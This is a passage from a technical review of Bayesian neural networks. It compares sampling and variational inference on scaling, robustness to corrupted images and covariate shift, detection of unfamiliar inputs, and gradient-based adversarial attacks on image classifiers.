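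In a separate experiment, Duffield and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on one book after another, using adapters. Ordinary training made the model worse on the earlier books. Fitting a Laplace approximation after each book and using it as the prior for the next largely prevented this. Sommer and Rügamer cite this work as a success for sampling adapters, but the adapter experiment used a Gaussian approximation and the sampling experiment did not use adapters. Variational versions of LoRA include BLoB, which fits Gaussians to adapter weights by backpropagation, and one that uses IVON.

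### The case for sampling, and the objections to it

Sommer and Rügamer argue in a 2026 position paper that sampling is about to replace optimisation-based approximations in Bayesian deep learning. They cite the running times described earlier and the flexibility of samples, which do not have to fit a family of distributions chosen in advance. They conclude that researchers should stop refining restrictive approximations and work on exploring the posterior with parallel chains and compressing the resulting samples. They also want researchers to compare methods on networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights, because toy models are a poor guide to practice and only crude approximations can run on networks with billions of weights.

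Sommer and Rügamer's evidence at scale is a table of four cases: the two image networks from the pSMILE paper, the 73-million-weight network and Llama 3. Sampling does better than the baseline on most of the measures, but the baselines are deep ensembles, stochastic weight averaging and one ordinary fine-tuned model, not variational inference. The developers of the sampler or its software ran every experiment, and two of the four cases come from Sommer and Rügamer's own group. They also say that sampling beat variational inference and the Laplace approximation on the ResNet-18. The claim about variational inference relies on the IVON run with the suspicious score, and the claim about Laplace is true for log-likelihood but not for accuracy.

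Sommer and Rügamer answer several objections to sampling. They agree that approximate methods fit better into the usual deep learning workflow, but blame this on a lack of good software for running chains and handling the samples. To the objection that some approximations provably recover certain properties of the posterior, they reply that the proofs rely on assumptions that often fail when the posterior has many modes. For instance, in the earlier example with two equal peaks at −5 and 5, a single Gaussian fitted to the peak at 5 has a mean of 5, while the posterior's mean is 0.

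Critics of sampling say that optimisation-based methods will always scale at least as well. Sommer and Rügamer concede that these methods may have some inherent advantage, but argue that better predictions justify sampling when the two approaches need similar computing resources. Current results support the critics on network size. Shen and colleagues trained 773 million weights from scratch with IVON, whereas the largest network in Sommer and Rügamer's table whose weights were all sampled has 73 million. Kim ran SGLD on 305 million weights, but started from a trained model, and SGLD did not clearly beat mean-field inference.

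Critics also object that nobody will store many copies of a model as large as GPT-5. Sommer and Rügamer reply that any organisation able to train such a model can also afford to store several copies, and that their argument mainly concerns smaller networks. This doesn't address whether the samples would be worth their cost.

They accept that the benefit of measuring epistemic uncertainty is still unclear when a language model writes freely, because many different next words can be reasonable and a spread-out prediction need not mean that the model lacks knowledge. They expect more benefit when a language model acts as a classifier, such as in sorting requests or supporting a medical diagnosis, and when its output must follow a fixed format, where an uncertain token could signal an error.

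## Does better inference make predictions more robust?

Most results so far come from test data that resemble the training data. In use, inputs change because cameras add noise, new kinds of object appear, and some people tamper with the inputs. The evidence differs for each of these changes. The most accurate sampler did worst on noisy images, although many people choose Bayesian methods because they expect them to cope better with such changes.

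### Corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues tested the classifiers from their CIFAR-10 comparison, all trained on clean images, on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and pixelation, at five intensities. The table gives the average accuracy over all corruptions and intensities. The last column gives the total variation distance from the HMC reference on the corrupted images.

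| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Points lost | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 89.64% | 70.91% | 18.73 | 0.133 |
| One trained network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 12.40 | 0.334 |
| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 87.46% | 73.42% | 14.04 | 0.205 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.45% | 75.40% | 11.05 | 0.245 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.63% | 76.43% | 13.20 | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 76.99% | 11.50 | 0.220 |
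| SGHMC | 89.38% | 78.20% | 11.18 | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80% | 10.52 | 0.214 |

HMC ranked first on clean images but last on corrupted ones, level with a single ordinary network. At the highest corruption intensities, the single network was better. On heavily pixelated images, which a person can still recognise, the single network had an accuracy of 69% and HMC had 44%.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that doing well on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly. The table supports this only loosely. Of the methods that need less compute than HMC, cyclical SGHMC is the closest to it, and it is less robust than SGHMC and SGLD. But its preconditioned version is the least robust of the four minibatch samplers, though it is no closer to HMC than plain SGHMC, and the single network is the furthest from HMC and almost as fragile as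 that version.

### Weights that the data leave free

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to weights that the training data do not determine. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use.

The corner pixels are zero in every MNIST training image. In a fully connected network, a first-layer weight attached to such a "dead" pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it cannot affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is exactly its prior, and HMC correctly samples from it. In ordinary training, the data give the weight no gradient, so weight decay shrinks it to zero.

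Suppose a network has 100 dead inputs and each weight has a prior variance of 0.2, the value Izmailov and colleagues used for HMC on CIFAR-10. If a corruption sets all 100 inputs to 1, they add nothing to the sum each first-layer unit computes in the ordinary network. In the Bayesian neural network, they add a random number with variance $100 \times 0.2 = 20$, which is a standard deviation of about 4.5.

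Suppose a ReLU unit's sum is 2 on the clean image. After the corruption, the sum is above 6 in almost a fifth of the sampled networks and negative in about a third, where the unit outputs zero. Every unit in the layer gets its own random shift, so the later layers receive mostly noise, and each sampled network is likely to make different errors from the others.

Averaging cancels these errors in a model that is linear in its weights, because the shifts average to zero and the mean prediction equals the ordinary model's. Non-linear units prevent this cancellation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks whose other weights are bounded, if the value of a dead input grows large enough, the class that a sampled network picks generally depends on its random weights and no longer on the rest of the image. The average of such networks gives the same answer for every image,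 so its accuracy is at the level of guessing.

On MNIST, HMC with a convolutional network and a Laplace prior dropped to chance accuracy on brightened and foggy digits, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%.

The argument about dead pixels also applies to any other linear combination of inputs that is constant over the training set. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior spread. Noise that changes the two pixels separately makes the output depend on that difference. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, so a corner that is always black doesn't cause this problem, but a linear relation that holds within every small patch does.

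If this account is right, noise should hurt HMC more than shifts or rotations do, because noise breaks relations between neighbouring pixels, whereas shifting or rotating a digit mostly preserves them. Noise did hurt HMC most, and HMC was most competitive on shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared digits. In a more direct test, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. HMC's accuracy fell, while the ordinary network's hardly changed. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

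The mechanism should also cause trouble on clean images when data are scarce, because a small training set contains many combinations of inputs that happen to be constant. The accuracies of a fully connected network on MNIST fit this:

| Training images | Ordinary training | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

This is some evidence against a common argument for Bayesian methods, that they help most when there are few data. But the result comes from one small network with a Gaussian prior, and HMC did well on the small regression problems described earlier.

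Results vary more under other kinds of shift. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate with HMC than with ordinary training, while fully connected networks showed little difference between methods. A CIFAR-10 classifier tested on a different collection of photographs did better with HMC than with ordinary training, but clearly worse than a deep ensemble. In another experiment, ten pixels revealed the class in the training images but not in the test images. With a convolutional network, HMC was 64% accurate, compared with 49% for a single network and 73% for an ensemble. The misleading pixels do affect the likelihood, so undetermined weights are not the problem in this case.

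### Why cheaper methods suffer less

A deep ensemble averages networks in which weight decay has shrunk the weights that the data don't determine, so none of the networks responds to a dead pixel. SWAG builds its Gaussian from late training steps, when these weights are close to zero and barely move. Dropout switches off parts of a network trained in the ordinary way.

Mean-field inference has no advantage on dead pixels, because its best fit, like the posterior, leaves weights that do not affect the output at their prior, even if the KL term is down-weighted. For combinations of inputs, however, the factorised form keeps it from matching the posterior. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the mean-field variance for the unfamiliar input (1, 1) was a tenth of the posterior's. This underestimate makes mean-field inference too certain away from the data, but it also keeps the random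 shift small when a corruption pushes an input there.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this with a fully connected network on MNIST.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Mean-field inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |
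| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |

Mean-field inference was far more robust than HMC to noise and brightness, and about equally robust to blur and scale. According to the theory, it has no advantage on MNIST's dead pixels, so its gains probably come from the many other directions in which the digits hardly vary. The theory does not explain why mean-field inference beat ordinary training on three of the corruptions.

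It also does not explain the results of the minibatch samplers, two of which were the most robust methods on CIFAR-10-C. SGLD targets the same posterior as HMC, so a long enough chain should also return undetermined weights to the prior. With the update rule given earlier, a step size of 0.000001 and a prior variance of 0.2, an undetermined weight needs about 400,000 steps to lose most of its dependence on its starting value. The chains in the CIFAR-10 comparison ran for about five million steps, so slow movement is unlikely to be the whole reason for SGLD's robustness.

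Izmailov and colleagues offered a different explanation in their original study, which may be part of the answer. A single HMC sample fits the training data less well than a network found by optimisation. On clean images, averaging the predictions of many samples more than makes up for this. On MNIST digits with strong noise (standard deviation 3), one ordinary network was right almost 60% of the time and one HMC sample only about 20%, a gap too large for averaging to close.

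### Changing the prior or the temperature

If the trouble is a wide prior in directions the data do not constrain, one can narrow the prior in those directions. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer that copies the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training inputs:

$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps every variance above zero. In a direction where the training inputs do not vary, the prior variance is $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the 100 dead inputs in the example would add a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1) to each unit's sum, instead of 20. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

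The prior improved HMC's accuracy on corrupted images for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and made it competitive with a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, however, HMC was still worse than a single ordinary network. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the prior helped little by itself. Brightening every pixel by the same amount changes a filter's output by that amount times the sum of the filter's weights, and adding a second prior that keeps this sum small did help. Heavy-tailed priors such as the Laplace and Student-t did not solve the problem.

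Lowering a sampler's temperature also narrows the distribution of the undetermined weights. At $T = 0.01$ the prior variance of 0.2 becomes 0.002, and the random shift in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 4.5. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC at $T = 0.001$ was about as robust to noise on MNIST as ordinary training. The later study confirmed the benefit for noise, but at $T = 0.01$ accuracy got worse on brightened and striped digits, and average accuracy over all corruptions barely changed. On CIFAR-10, lowering the temperature also reduced accuracy on clean images. The debate over cold posteriors concerned clean test data, and the best temperature for that data may not be best under shift.

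Two papers from 2022 address the same problem. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* covers networks that have already been trained, and *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* covers networks that put the randomness on units instead of weights. The clinical prior of Lechuga López and colleagues, described earlier, also uses corrupted inputs, but to make predictions on them more uncertain rather than more accurate.

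### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier may be able to detect that an object is unfamiliar even when it cannot identify it. To test this, researchers usually train a classifier on one data set, mix test images from that set with images from another, and check whether the classifier is less certain about the images from the other set. The score is again the AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

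Izmailov and colleagues ran this test with their CIFAR-10 classifiers, using foreign images from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10, and from SVHN, which contains house numbers. They compared HMC with a deep ensemble and two specialised detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN adjusts the temperature of an ordinary network's output and changes the input slightly. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those of the training classes.

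| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly better than the ensemble, but its margin on CIFAR-100 was too small to mean much. On SVHN, the easier task, both were well behind the specialised detectors. The test did not include mean-field inference or a minibatch sampler, so it cannot show whether sampling or variational inference is better.

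The choice of uncertainty measure may have worsened HMC's results. Izmailov and colleagues used the confidence of the averaged prediction, which does not reflect whether the sampled networks disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10, using deep ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation. Mutual information, which does depend on disagreement, was best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, although according to the paper this result can depend on the particular shift.

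Recent benchmarks still offer little direct comparison of sampling and variational inference. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares mean-field variational inference with deep ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation on ten image data sets, but includes no sampler. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with variational inference, dropout and ensembles, and also includes no sampler. By contrast, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses HMC as the reference for judging variational inference and ensembles.

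The closest thing to a direct comparison is about calibration. *VIKING* (2025) introduces a variational method and compares it with SGLD and an ensemble of five networks at a similar computing budget. The ensemble predicted best, but the variational method was better calibrated than both the ensemble and SGLD. SGLD ran for 300 passes through the data and kept one network every 50 passes after a warm-up of 50, which gives about five networks. This run was a small fraction of the length of Izmailov and colleagues' chains, so the comparison shows little about what a sampler can do with more time.

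*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles that add local uncertainty to each member by making it an approximate Bayesian network, such as a SWAG fit. With few members, the Bayesian ensembles were better both at predicting on familiar data and at detecting foreign data. With 10 or 20 members, they were still better at detection, but the plain ensembles predicted better on familiar data. On a data set of molecules, a plain ensemble of weight-averaged networks beat the SWAG version at detection as well. The best approximation varied with the data set and the model, which is a reason to distrust any ranking based on a single data set or model.

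Methods that need much less compute do well when the goal is only to detect unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty in general, but they place some methods that need only one network and one forward pass in the top tier for this task. Like the Mahalanobis detector, these methods directly measure distance from the training data.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty depends on which weight settings remain plausible, and that it need not grow with distance from the data. A linear classifier, for example, makes very confident predictions for inputs far from its decision boundary, even when those inputs are unlike the training data. A poor score at detecting such inputs may therefore reflect the exact posterior rather than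 a fault in the approximation, and a good score is weak evidence of accurate inference.

Detecting strange inputs is also somewhat in tension with robustness to corruption. The random shifts from undetermined weights make sampled networks disagree on strange inputs, which helps to flag them, but also on photographs with a little noise. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue against accepting this and using Bayesian networks only to flag such images, because a good account of uncertainty should not express near-total ignorance about an image that is still clearly recognisable, and because deep ensembles improve on ordinary training at both detection and robustness. HMC's probabilities did not make up for its lower accuracy either. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its log-likelihood and calibration were much worse than the ensemble's, and under some corruptions worse than a single network's.

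### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Many attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find the small changes that would increase the loss the most.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) makes a theoretical case that Bayesian averaging removes this information. It considers a very large network with unlimited data. Natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and in this limit every fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on that surface. The loss can then change only in directions that lead off the surface. For any network whose loss rises in one such direction, another network gives identical answers on the surface but has a loss that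 rises in the opposite direction. Both fit the data equally well, and a sufficiently vague prior gives them equal weight. Their gradients cancel, so the average gradient over the posterior is zero.

A prediction averaged over networks can have zero gradient at an image and still lose confidence when the image changes. Suppose two networks both give the right class a probability of 0.88, and a change of size $\delta$ to the image moves their outputs before the final sigmoid from 2 to $2 + 3\delta$ and $2 - 3\delta$. The slopes cancel at $\delta = 0$, but at $\delta = 1$ the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.27, and their average has dropped to 0.63.

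Carbone and colleagues tested the idea with HMC and variational inference on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The average gradient shrank as they added more sampled networks, and it shrank faster with HMC. Under two standard attacks on MNIST, the HMC network kept an accuracy of 96% and 97%, and the variational one about 94%. Across more than a thousand networks, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust, whereas the more accurate variational networks seemed less robust. These results suggested that better inference improves robustness. However, the paper acknowledged that no real network reaches the theoretical limit, that nobody can measure how close a network is to it, and that the experiments covered only two attacks.

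Carbone and colleagues found that random changes of the same size as the attacks did more damage, lowering the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 85%. They took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, but it could equally point to a faulty attack, since an attack that works properly should do at least as much harm as random noise.

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues re-examined the public code behind four papers that reported robustness or reliable detection of attacks, and found it faulty. The four included Carbone and colleagues' paper and its follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Numerical errors had turned many gradients into zeros, and the code had not aimed the attack at the averaged prediction. After they corrected these errors, accuracy under the stronger attack fell from the reported 97% to 2% for HMC,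 and from 94% to below 1% for mean-field inference. They do not dispute the theorem about the infinite limit, only the claim that the experiments support it.

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests with standard attack strengths. The table gives the accuracy of a four-layer convolutional network.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
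| One ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |

The Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary one, and HMC was no better than mean-field inference. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and without HMC, the variational methods and dropout did equally badly. Although the networks are small, the results are informative because small networks are where HMC had seemed to offer protection.

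Feng and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could at least reveal an attack. They mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, rejected the ones the model was least certain about, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejected the clean images first 12.5%. Their strongest attack targeted both the prediction and the uncertainty.

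| Data | HMC | Mean-field inference |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.2% | 20.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 41.3% | 24.9% |

Neither method detected attacks reliably, but HMC kept noticeably more of its detection ability than mean-field inference did, and on MNIST it did better than random. HMC also did better on unfamiliar images altered to look familiar, scoring 47% on MNIST against 18% for mean-field inference. These are the study's only results suggesting that more accurate inference helps against an attacker. The advantage may not hold, because the attacks tested were not made as strong as possible.

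Later work has mostly accepted the negative result. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) assumes that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness. According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples, is the only defence that has held up against attacks of standard strength for nearly a decade. One can combine it with Bayesian inference, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) builds such defences into the training of variational networks.
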